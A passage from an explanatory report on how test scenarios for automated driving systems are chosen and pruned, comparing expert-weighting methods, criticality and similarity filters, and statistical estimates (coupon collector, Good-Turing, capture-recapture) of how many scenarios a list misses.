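| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 85% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Calibration dominates because calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds, while information scores seldom vary by more than a small factor. Low calibration scores are common. In 45 published studies that Calleo re-analysed, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05.

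The model averages the experts' whole probability distributions. IDEA averages the ends of their ranges, which is simpler but can give misleading results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider almost impossible.

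### Performance weights against equal weights

Researchers have disputed for nearly two decades whether the seed questions are worth the trouble. In the simplest test, they score the weighted panel and an equally weighted one on the seed questions used to set the weights. In a stricter test, they set the weights using about 80% of the questions and score both panels on the rest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports the result for the 45 early studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 later ones, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended that set to 49.

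| Studies | Questions used for scoring | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 45, up to 2006 | The same ones | 44 |
| 33, from 2006 to 2015 | The same ones | 32 |
| 33, from 2006 to 2015 | Held back | 26 |
| 49, after 2006 | Held back | 42 |

If the two kinds of weight were equally good, 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely. But a win here means a higher product of calibration and information, which the method is designed to maximise. On the held-back questions, the weighted panels had a lower calibration score than the equally weighted ones, 0.43 against 0.54, and won because their ranges were narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence, as a safety engineer might, could reasonably prefer equal weights on the same evidence. The two later analyses are also not independent of the method's inventor, since Cooke is an author of both.

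Critics have tested the method by holding back one question at a time. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the panel on that question. The objection is sound, and their own test, which holds back several questions at once, should be less biased.

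Another criticism is that good performance on ten questions may be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by repeatedly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They didn't, so some people are better than others at judging uncertainty. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Bolger and Rowe's related point that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

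Calleo shows that the uncertainty can be larger than it looks. The calibration formula treats the seed questions as independent, but they may not be. One study asked for the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016, and an unexpected worldwide surge would make an expert wrong about most regions at once. In three studies of this kind, 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also reports that, in simulated panels tested on new questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by roughly 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most of the advantage disappeared.

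The size of the benefit also depends on the panel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but fragile when some were unreliable. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied Cooke's weights to the reef data and concluded that the weights can improve the result, but that improvement can't be guaranteed in advance.

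If a team only wants a best estimate, asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting their answers by performance. Across about 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Typical errors were therefore only about 1.13 times as large with equal weights as with performance weights. A driving team with little time could reasonably ask five to nine people for ranges, weight them equally, and use seed questions only for numbers that a lot depends on.

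### Applying the methods to driving scenarios

All of these tests concern quantities with known answers. They measure how well a panel answers the questions it is given, not whether a list of scenarios is complete. An expert could estimate the frequency of short cut-ins perfectly and still not think of including a lorry losing its load.

Performance weights could even harm a list of scenarios. Expert C in the table sensibly has no influence on the panel's numbers, but may be the only expert who thought of a wheelchair user at an icy crossing. A team should therefore keep every expert's scenarios and apply the weights only to the estimates.

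An analyst could draw seed questions from motorway recordings, for example by asking experts for the shortest gap among the 362 cut-ins that de Gelder and Op den Camp found, or the hardest braking by a leading car. Ten questions about the same few motorways near Cologne would have the weakness that Calleo describes, so the analyst would need recordings from several places. An expert who answers questions about ordinary traffic well might still misjudge events too rare to appear in any recording.

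Published examples of these methods being used to choose driving scenarios are hard to find. Neurohr and colleagues describe experts drawing scenarios from laws, regulations, system specifications and safety analyses, but drawing on these sources does not combine several people's judgments. The closest example of Delphi is *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), in which 19 researchers met for a workshop and answered repeated surveys, seeing the results of each before the next. In the surveys, they weighted criteria and rated harms and benefits but did not select tests. Specialists at the French transport ministry's 2024 seminar did write down scenarios of their own.

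Companies may use formal methods without publishing the results. If they don't use them, effort and expense are unlikely to be the main reason. The reef study took five weeks and needed little more than a conference call, email and PDF forms.

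## Ranking scenarios, setting weights and cutting the list

Keeping every expert's scenarios makes a list more complete, but usually too long to run. Physical testing limits its length the most. *Minimum Critical Test Scenario Set Selection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tóth and Szalay, 2025) notes that anti-lock brakes once needed perhaps 10 to 15 test runs, while some of today's driver-assistance functions can need more than 100. Teams therefore drop scenarios outside the design domain, rank the rest, limit the values of each parameter and remove tests that look alike. Any of these cuts can remove a scenario that would have exposed a fault.

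### Relevance to the design domain

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter on possible scenarios. In practice, this filter can be a database query. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents a framework in which engineers work out the relevant scenarios from the ODD and the system's requirements, then search several connected databases, some built from expert knowledge and others from accidents or everyday driving. SUNRISE, an EU research project that ended in August 2025, designed a system for such queries, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

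A query finds only the scenarios that match its terms. An engineer testing a driving system designed for motorways might exclude pedestrians because the law bans them there. That would also exclude a driver who gets out after a breakdown to put up a warning triangle, even though this happens on motorways.

### Exposure, severity and criticality

A team can rank the remaining scenarios by how often the situation occurs and how bad the outcome would be. The ISO 26262 ratings from the pod workshop are a ready-made scheme for this. Exposure has four classes, from situations that most drivers meet less than once a year (1) to those that occur on almost every drive (4). Severity and controllability each have three classes that count towards a level, with 3 the worst. The standard sets out the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives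 C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a team uses this scheme to rank scenarios and keeps only levels B and above. A wheelchair user stuck on an icy crossing might score 3 for severity, 3 for controllability and 1 for exposure, for a total of 7, so the team drops the scenario. It keeps an everyday situation that is just as hard to control but causes only light injuries, because that scores 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. A situation that is rare for one driver can also be frequent across a fleet. If an average driver meets it once in ten years, 10,000 automated cars that drive as much as average drivers will meet it about 1,000 times a year.

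Johansson and Sanfridson argue that the standard's procedure doesn't directly suit automated driving. There may be too many situations to rate, and the system's own decisions change how often it gets into them. For example, a car that slows down near parked vans has fewer close encounters with children than one would expect from a human driver's record. They instead propose limiting how often each class of consequence may occur.

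Criticality is easier to calculate than exposure, but the choice of measure matters a great deal. In the 3,620 cut-in simulations by de Gelder and Op den Camp, a simulated driver that brakes early and gently had 387 collisions, but the time to collision fell below one second in only 205 runs. A team that kept only those runs would have discarded at least 182 of the collisions. In many of these, the other car probably hit the automated one from the side, so it was never in front and the simulation never calculated a time to collision.

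*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) distinguishes the scenarios that are critical from those that a measure flags as critical and those that the measure can be applied to. The remedy for a mismatch between these groups is to pick several measures that together suit the application.

Criticality also depends on the driver. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran 4,820 simulations in which the car ahead brakes. One driver model, which ignores the leading car's deceleration, crashed in 2,202 of them, and another crashed in six. This dependence also weakens rankings based on recordings of human drivers. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that a situation that is critical for a person may be less so for an automated vehicle. A situation can also be more critical for the automated vehicle, as with the car that stopped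 slightly over the lane line.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) suggests keeping all of the most critical scenarios when cutting the list, even if some less critical ones also remain. It adds that wrongly rejecting critical scenarios is very common in practice.

### Ranges and steps

Next, somebody has to decide where each parameter's range begins and ends and how far apart the tested values are. De Gelder and Op den Camp found 20,351 cases of a leading car braking in their motorway recordings but simulated only the 482 in which it braked harder than 2 m/s². That limit was reasonable for a study of driver models, but in a test suite it would remove every case in which a car slows gently for a long time and the system fails to notice.

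Even when the range of test values is right, the steps between them can be large enough to hide a failure. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 110 km/h when another car cuts in ahead of it at 85 km/h. Under the EU formula, with seated and belted passengers, the system has to avoid a crash if the gap at the start is more than about 13.7 metres. If engineers test only gaps of 10, 20 and 30 metres, a crash at 10 metres is allowed and 20 metres is fairly easy, so a system that crashed at every gap from 14 to 19 metres could still pass.

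*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) credits Mori and colleagues with showing that a grid of parameter values can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes. A grid with smaller steps requires many more tests, so some methods search for critical values instead. Engineers can also reduce the number of tests by using fewer parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a simpler description is sometimes better, even if it reproduces real driving less accurately, because its parameter space is easier to cover. They recommend that UN Regulation 157 require a justification for the parameters chosen.

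### Near-duplicates

To remove near-duplicates, a team needs a measure of how different two scenarios are. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding failures in simulation, describes each failure by the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles just before they collide, and counts two failures as one if their descriptions are close enough. The researchers set the cut-off using about 100 scenarios that people had hand-picked as similar or distinct, so human judgment determines which failures the software treats as the same. They also compare the order of events, because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions can look distinct when only the positions and speeds are compared.

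*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, builds up a small set of scenarios instead of cutting down a large one. It repeatedly adds the scenario that is farthest from those already chosen. This favours unusual scenarios, whereas a cut-off keeps whatever passes it. Both approaches ignore any difference that the scenario descriptions leave out, even though a learned system may respond to it.

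### A questionnaire and a thousand test runs

Tóth and Szalay's study, from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, combines several of these steps to choose track tests for an automated vehicle before it first goes on public roads. Tóth (2025) writes in *Methodology of highly automated and autonomous road vehicle testing*, the summary of his doctoral thesis, that test houses often write test plans ad hoc, relying on engineers' intuition and experience.

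The researchers collected 1,052 test runs from 19 existing regulations, standards and consumer-test protocols. The manufacturer fills in a form with 23 questions about the vehicle, 13 of which affect the selection. A spreadsheet turns the answers into a vector of 22 numbers, mostly ones and zeros, for properties such as "drives on motorways" or "can change lanes". Every test run has a similar vector. The spreadsheet compares the two using weighted cosine similarity, which is

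Σ wᵢqᵢrᵢ / (√Σ wᵢqᵢ² × √Σ wᵢrᵢ²)

where q is the vehicle's vector, r the test run's and w the weights. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the method keeps runs above a threshold.

Here is a small example with three properties instead of 22:

| | Keeps its lane | Turns at junctions | Changes lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The similarity is 1.33 / (√2.33 × √1.33), or about 0.76. If changing lanes had a weight of 1, it would be 2 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the run is dropped if the weight is 0.33 and kept if it is 1. Both weights are legitimate, since the study's weight for changing lanes can vary between 0.33 and 1 depending on the manufacturer's answers.

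The formula also gives lower scores to tests that concentrate on one ability. With equal weights, a run that tests only lane keeping scores 0.58 for a vehicle with three abilities and 0.35 for one with eight. A fixed threshold could therefore drop simple tests because the vehicle has more abilities. Tóth and Szalay suggest lowering the threshold for more highly automated vehicles, which would offset this, and for heavy vehicles in cities. They leave the exact value to the user and don't report the one they used.

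The main example is a car that drives itself on motorways and parks itself. The comparison found 390 relevant runs. Removing similar ones left 76, and reviewers judged 13 of those not necessarily relevant to the car. For a car with only the motorway function, the corresponding numbers were 221, 38 and 4. For a parking system, they were 136, 56 and 10.

Small errors in the form could affect these numbers. The motorway car operates at 65 to 130 km/h, but the published example marks it as relevant to tests at 30 to 50 km/h and not to tests at 50 to 100 km/h. This may be only a misprint. The selection also doesn't use the answer about sensors, so a car with only cameras gets the same list as one that also has radar and lidar.

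### What counted as similar

The step from 390 runs to 76 removed far more of the relevant tests than it kept. It uses a second vector of 11 numbers that describes the test itself. Speeds are in hundreds of kilometres per hour, and other features have codes, such as 1 for daylight and −1 for night. The method sorts the runs by a single similarity score, then removes one of two neighbouring runs if the distance between them is below a threshold.

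In one pair of scenarios, the test car drove at 100 km/h behind a car doing 70 in the first, and at 90 km/h behind a car doing 60 in the second. The distance between the two scenarios was √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, and the researchers kept the faster one. Few engineers would object to that choice, but the researchers preferred a threshold of 1. At that threshold, two neighbouring runs that differ only in the test car's speed count as duplicates unless the speeds are at least 100 km/h apart.

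The vector leaves out the distance between the vehicles and how hard the other one brakes, so the 15-metre and 20-metre cut-ins would have identical vectors. The paper's main text lists the type of target as part of the vector, but the appendix gives it no number and says the filter doesn't use it. If the appendix is right, the method could treat a child and an adult crossing the road as the same test.

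Tóth and Szalay concluded from their checks that the filter removed only highly similar runs. That may be true of the runs they looked at, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. They also tried Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences instead of taking the straight-line distance. It kept more runs at the same threshold, and they recommend it for a fuller list.

### Three earlier plans

The study also applied the method to three vehicles from a test house's past projects, for which engineers had written test plans without it.

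| Vehicle | Tests in the old plan | Matched by the method | Runs the method kept | Judged not fully relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, more complex people mover | 46 | 21 | 65 | 2 |
| Slower, simpler people mover | 25 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| Car with a motorway function | 38 | 17 | 76 | 13 |

Reviewers accepted 168 of the 189 runs that the method kept, including, for each vehicle, several that the old plans lacked. This is useful evidence that a systematic search can find standard tests that engineers have overlooked. But the method matched only 52 of the 109 tests in the old plans, even though the researchers let a whole group of runs count as a match for one old test.

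They attribute the low match partly to the many similar tests in the old plans, which the filter removed. They also found that most of the matching tests were well-defined ones that engineers had reused with few changes. Tests that the engineers had adapted to the vehicle therefore seem more likely to be missing from the new lists, and the engineers' judgment may have added most to those tests. The study doesn't separate the 57 unmatched tests into redundant and valuable ones, so it doesn't show whether the new lists were better.

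The evaluation is also circular, because the weights came from expert judgment and experts then decided whether the results were relevant. The runs came from existing rules, so the method can't produce a scenario in which a lorry loses its load unless a rule already includes one. Tóth has worked since 2020 for the test house that supplied the data, which gave him detailed knowledge of the practice but makes independent reviewers more desirable. Nobody ran the selected tests to see whether they revealed more faults than the old ones. Tóth and Szalay acknowledge that the weights need further work, that the database may lack rare cases and extreme weather, and that the effect on safety is untested.

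### Grouping roads by how the system drives

In January 2026, Ali, Stocco and colleagues published a method that judges similarity partly by what the system does (*Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*). They used 32,580 simulated roads and DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. A test fails if the car leaves the road, which happened on 345 roads, or about 1%.

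The method first divides each road into straight sections, left curves and right curves. It then compares sections by the shape of the curve and by how the car drove there, giving the two equal weight. It measures the driving by how much the car's speed, steering and rate of turn varied and how far it strayed from its intended path. The software groups similar sections, picks up to three from each group, and keeps the roads that contain them.

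This reduced the suite by 89% on average. The paper's abstract says the smaller suite kept 79% of the failing roads, but its conclusion says 73%, which matches the average of the detailed results. Those results range from 44% to 100% across 35 batches of roads. A team using the method would save most of its simulation time and, on average, lose about a quarter of the known failures.

Ali and colleagues' method found far more failures when it grouped road sections by driving data as well as shape. In one of the three sets of roads, it found 18% of the failures using shape alone and 82% using both. The shape-only version had kept about 18% of the roads in that set, so picking the same number at random would have done about as well. In the other two sets, the method found 5% and 3% of the failures using shape alone, and 70% and 65% using both.

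That result casts doubt on the Budapest method, which also compares test descriptions without using any data on how the vehicle behaves. The evidence is indirect, because a lane-keeping network on empty roads is much simpler than a vehicle in traffic. Tóth and Szalay also wanted a list before the first road tests, when a test house may have no driving data. Ali and colleagues' method requires each road to have been driven once already, so it is best suited to retesting a system after an update.

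They also ranked the roads, with the selected ones first and the rest held back for later. Within each group, sharp and varied curves, difficult driving and past failures move a road up the list. The average failing road came between 3% and 18% of the way down, depending on the batch. However, some of this success comes from the ranking's design, because it rewards past failures and the driving data came from the same network.

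When the researchers ran the selected roads with Chauffeur, a network of a different design, its failures overlapped with DAVE-2's by only 34% on average. They advise teams testing several systems to rely mainly on road shape, which carries over better between networks. But selecting roads by shape alone found few failures even for DAVE-2, so a team with a new system would probably do better to drive all the roads once in simulation before cutting any.

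## Estimating how much a scenario list misses

A team needs some idea of how many scenarios never got onto its list. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes it. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

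Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a group from the part they have seen, as ecologists do to work out how many species live in a forest. To estimate the number of unknown scenarios this way, somebody first has to decide when two events count as the same type, and the estimates depend heavily on that decision.

### Coverage by tags

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure coverage with tags, which are labels for features of the design domain, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". They sort recorded scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and count how many scenarios in each category have each tag. If a team wants n examples of every pairing of a tag with a category, its coverage is

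Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N is the number of examples of a pairing and the sum runs over all pairings. Because of the minimum, thousands of examples of one pairing can't make up for the absence of another.

Pairing 18 tags with 10 categories gave 180 combinations for the highD motorway recordings to cover. The rarest combination had 12 examples, so coverage was 100% when the target was 10 examples of each (n = 10). When the target was 100 (n = 100), that combination and eight others fell short, and coverage dropped to about 97%.

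The 18 tags describe the types, positions, speeds and movements of the surrounding vehicles. The only vehicle types are cars and trucks, and no tags cover weather or light. Adding a tag for motorcycles would leave ten of the 190 pairings empty and lower coverage for n = 10 to about 95%. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object that tags depend on expert knowledge and can't be used to detect unknown scenarios outside them. Taking tags from the standard ISO 34504 should keep a team from forgetting the common ones.

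De Gelder and colleagues also check the categories against the recordings by calculating the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that fitted the ten categories. This check can reveal a missing category that nobody had named, as long as the event is in the data. But a high share is easy to reach, because adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise it to 100%, and so would adding one as vague as "driving on a motorway".

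### Combinations of features

Pairing one tag with one category still leaves out most combinations, and even a crude description produces many. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses an example with two values each for weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, which makes 32 categories.

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) arranged features of urban driving in a tree, so that a lane change, for example, is possible only on a road with several lanes. They used the tree to calculate how many combinations of features could occur. They then ran simulated traffic in three towns, treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test, and obtained 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 short segments.

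| Features combined | Share of possible combinations seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
| Movements of other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The same driving therefore gives 100% or 26% coverage, depending on which features the analysts combine. The low figure may overstate what was missed, because some of the 3,702 unseen combinations may be impossible or may never occur in that simulator, where vehicles hardly ever overtook. High figures also need care, because they cover only the features in the tree. Schallau and colleagues left out roadworks because the simulator had none, so even full coverage of all features would have included no roadworks.

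The count also gives common and very rare combinations equal weight. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads, signs and road users, 15 of the 175 combinations they observed accounted for three quarters of the segments, so collecting more traffic of this kind mostly produces more examples of those 15.

### Waiting for the last type

Suppose traffic contained 20 scenario types, all equally common. The first observation is always a new type. Once 19 types have turned up, only one observation in 20 will be the missing type, so the wait for it averages 20 observations. Adding the waits for all the types gives

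20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72

The last three types take up half of the 72. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after promotions that put coupons in packets of cereal. In the example in *Applying coupon-collecting theory to computer-aided assessments* (2010), a shopper has to buy 29 packets on average to collect all 10 coupons.

Some scenario types are rarer than others, and the number of observations needed to see every type depends mostly on the rarest. A type with frequency p appears at least once in n observations with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 2,995 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing the type. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires 3/p observations.

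Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn this into a rule for when to stop collecting data:

1. Engineers sort their recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. They add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a low frequency, and scale the other frequencies down to make room.
3. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times.
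4. The engineers read off how many draws are enough in, say, 95% of the runs.
5. If they have already recorded more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, they stop.

Hauer and colleagues tried the rule on four sets of frequencies. They invented three of the sets and derived the other, which has six types, from real driving data.

| Known types | Frequency of the rarest | New type 1 in 1,000 | New type 1 in 10,000 | New type 1 in 100,000 |
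|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, motorway | 1 in 40 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45, motorway | 1 in 333 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6, city | 1 in 526 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30, city | 1 in 10,000 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these results are close to 3/p for the imaginary type. The exceptions in the bottom row occur because some known types are at least as rare as the imaginary one. Two results in the last column are about 11% higher than the formula gives. The known types are too common to explain the difference, so those simulations may contain an error.

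### What the stopping rule doesn't establish

For the motorway with 45 types, Hauer and colleagues imagine a collection of 50,000 scenarios. At a 99% threshold, the rule requires 46,561 scenarios for a new type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. If such a type existed, the collection would therefore have had a 99% chance of including it. Hauer and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with a probability of 99%, no unknown type this common exists. The calculation doesn't support that claim, because the probability that such a type exists also depends on how likely it was before anyone looked.

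The rule also applies to only one unknown type at a time. If there were 100 unknown types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a collection of 46,561 scenarios would include all of them only about 38% of the time.

The engineers have to choose the frequency below which they will ignore a scenario, and Hauer and colleagues admit that this is difficult. Even a scenario that accounts for only 1 in 100,000 encounters can come up often across a fleet. If each car met 50 scenarios an hour, a single car would meet this one about once every 2,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would meet it about every two hours. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if many dangerous circumstances are each very rare, finding enough of them before deployment may be unaffordable.

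The formula also assumes that the observations are independent and come from the traffic the system will meet. Neither assumption fits ordinary recordings well. A single traffic jam can supply hundreds of similar cases of braking, and the team learns much less from these than from hundreds of cases recorded on different days. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains.

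The sorting in the first step can also hide new types. For the six-type city data, researchers defined the types by hand and then assigned every recording to one of them. Hauer and colleagues note that this prevents the discovery of new types. If the only types were following, cutting in and turning, researchers would probably file a lorry losing its load under following.

An alternative is to apply the coupon collector's problem to failures instead of scenario types. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) treats each region of the parameter space where a system fails as a coupon and each random test as a draw. Counting failures is closer to what a tester wants to know, but a failure that occurs in one test in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 tests to find with 95% confidence.

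### The chance that the next scenario is new

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the approximate chance that the next observation is a new type, without using an imaginary type. The team divides the number of types it has seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 12 types have each turned up exactly once in 400 observations, the chance is about 12/400, or 3%.

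*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives an intuitive reason why this works. If the team sets aside one of the 400 observations, its type will be missing from the other 399 only if the team saw that type once. This is true of 12 of the 400 observations, so an observation drawn after the other 399 would have been of a new type 3% of the time.

The 3% is a share of traffic, so it doesn't give the number of missing types. It could consist of six types at 0.5% each, in which case the list is nearly finished, or of 300 types at 0.01% each. A dangerous type also counts no more than an equally common harmless one. A wheelchair user getting stuck on an icy crossing is so rare that it would add almost nothing to the 3%.

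The estimate is also rough for small samples. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for n observations. With 400 observations, the typical error in that worst case is 3.9 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Many kinds of traffic would produce a smaller error, but the team doesn't know in advance which kind it has. About 24,000 observations would reduce the worst-case error to half a percentage point.

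Finer categories raise the estimate. If engineers split cut-ins by the colour of the other car, more types will occur only once, and the list will look less complete. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* how strong this effect can be in other fields, by measuring how much of a dataset belongs to states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, describing each moment only by the person's activity gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to states with fewer than five examples. The share was about the same when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code.

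Pal and colleagues calculated their results from observed frequencies, although they present the method as Good-Turing. Observed frequencies give a state that nobody has observed a probability of zero, so the 95% describes rare states in the data and excludes unseen ones. Pal and colleagues also define a version that weights each state by its consequences, which would help with the wheelchair user only after somebody had thought of her.

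The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much an expert workshop has left to find. Of the 122 difficult conditions from Zhu's workshops, 15 came up in more than one of the ten scenarios. If the 122 were all distinct, the other 107 came up once each. The 15 came up between two and ten times each, so there were between 137 and 257 mentions in total. The Good-Turing estimate is then that 42% to 78% of the conditions from another, similar scenario would have been new. Experts don't draw conditions at random, so this range is only indicative, but it is far too high for a team that is considering stopping.

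### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing items directly. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it.

Two teams of experts can do the same with scenarios. Suppose one team lists 60, the other lists 50, and 40 are on both lists. The first team found 40 of the second team's 50 scenarios, or 80%. If it found 80% of all scenarios too, its 60 are 80% of the total, and the total is

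60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different scenarios, so both teams missed an estimated five.

The calculation assumes that the first team is equally likely to find a scenario whether or not the second team found it. This is usually false for experts who share a background. The examples below all have 120 real scenarios. In the first row, each team has a 45% chance of listing any given scenario. In the other two, each team has an 80% chance of listing any given scenario in the half that is easy for it, and a 10% chance for any in the half that is hard for it.

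| | Each team lists | On both lists | Estimated missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios equally easy | 54 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Both teams find the same half hard | 54 | 39 | 6 | 51 |
| The teams find opposite halves hard | 54 | 10 | 205 | 22 |

The two teams with the same blind spots miss the most scenarios but get the lowest estimate of how many they missed. Their lists overlap heavily because both contain the easy scenarios, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. Teams with different specialities, which the previous sections recommended for making a long list, get an estimate that is far too high. That error is safer because it only leads them to keep looking.

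Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects the reviewers of a document have missed. The estimates are often too low when there are only a few reviewers. Estimates of missed scenarios would probably be too low as well, since the participants in the Oklahoma experiments tended to overlook the same answers.

More experts allow a more cautious calculation. Pal and colleagues mention a lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao developed for counting species. For k experts, the number of missing scenarios is at least about

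((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of scenarios that exactly one expert listed and f₂ the number that exactly two listed. A lower bound can still be far below the truth. Take the earlier panel of four experts who all find the same half of the scenarios hard, with a 5% chance of naming each of those and a 55% chance for the rest. If there were 200 scenarios, the four would miss about 86, and the bound would come to about 14.

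The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of which entries match. One team may write "a child runs out between two parked vans" and the other "a pedestrian appears from behind a parked vehicle". If a strict reader accepts only 30 matches instead of 40 between the lists of 60 and 50, the estimated total rises from 75 to 100, and the number missed from 5 to 20. It would be better if someone outside both teams did the matching before anyone calculated the estimate.

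### Motorway scenarios sorted by a neural network

If people's categories are the weak point, a computer could make the categories instead. Roßberg and colleagues tried this in June 2025 with a neural network and 14,058 scenarios extracted from the highD recordings. Each scenario contains the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. The network compresses a scenario into a list of numbers, replaces the list with the closest of a fixed number of templates, and approximates the vehicles' movements from that template. The templates gradually move towards the data during training, and each one then serves as a category.

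The researchers made three catalogues with room for 64, 128 and 256 categories. The network used every category in the first two catalogues and 253 in the third. They then applied Hauer and colleagues' stopping rule with a 95% threshold to find out how many scenarios a complete dataset would need.

| Categories | New type 1 in 1,000 | New type 1 in 10,000 | New type 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
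| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By this rule, the 14,058 scenarios are enough only for 64 categories and a new type as common as 1 in 1,000. The figures are approximate because the researchers ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions needed for the precision they wanted. The results in the last column have standard deviations of roughly 70,000 to 80,000.

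The results are compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types didn't matter, although Roßberg and colleagues say the two conflict. Rare types matter in both studies, and dividing the same data into more categories makes some of them rare. One or two odd scenarios could explain the jump from 3,853 to 29,986. The network trained on 9,841 scenarios, so a category that contained just one of them would have a frequency of 1 in 9,841 and would require about 29,500 samples by itself.

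The researchers had also balanced the data so that keeping the lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. This helps the network learn about lane changes, but on a real motorway most vehicles keep their lane most of the time. The table therefore doesn't show how much driving a company would have to record.

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that they lack a reliable measure for choosing the number of categories. Too few categories put dissimilar scenarios together, and too many make completeness very hard to achieve. With 253 categories instead of 64, the network's error in reconstructing unfamiliar scenarios fell from 4.4 to 2.7, but it was hardly any better at predicting whether a vehicle was about to change lane.

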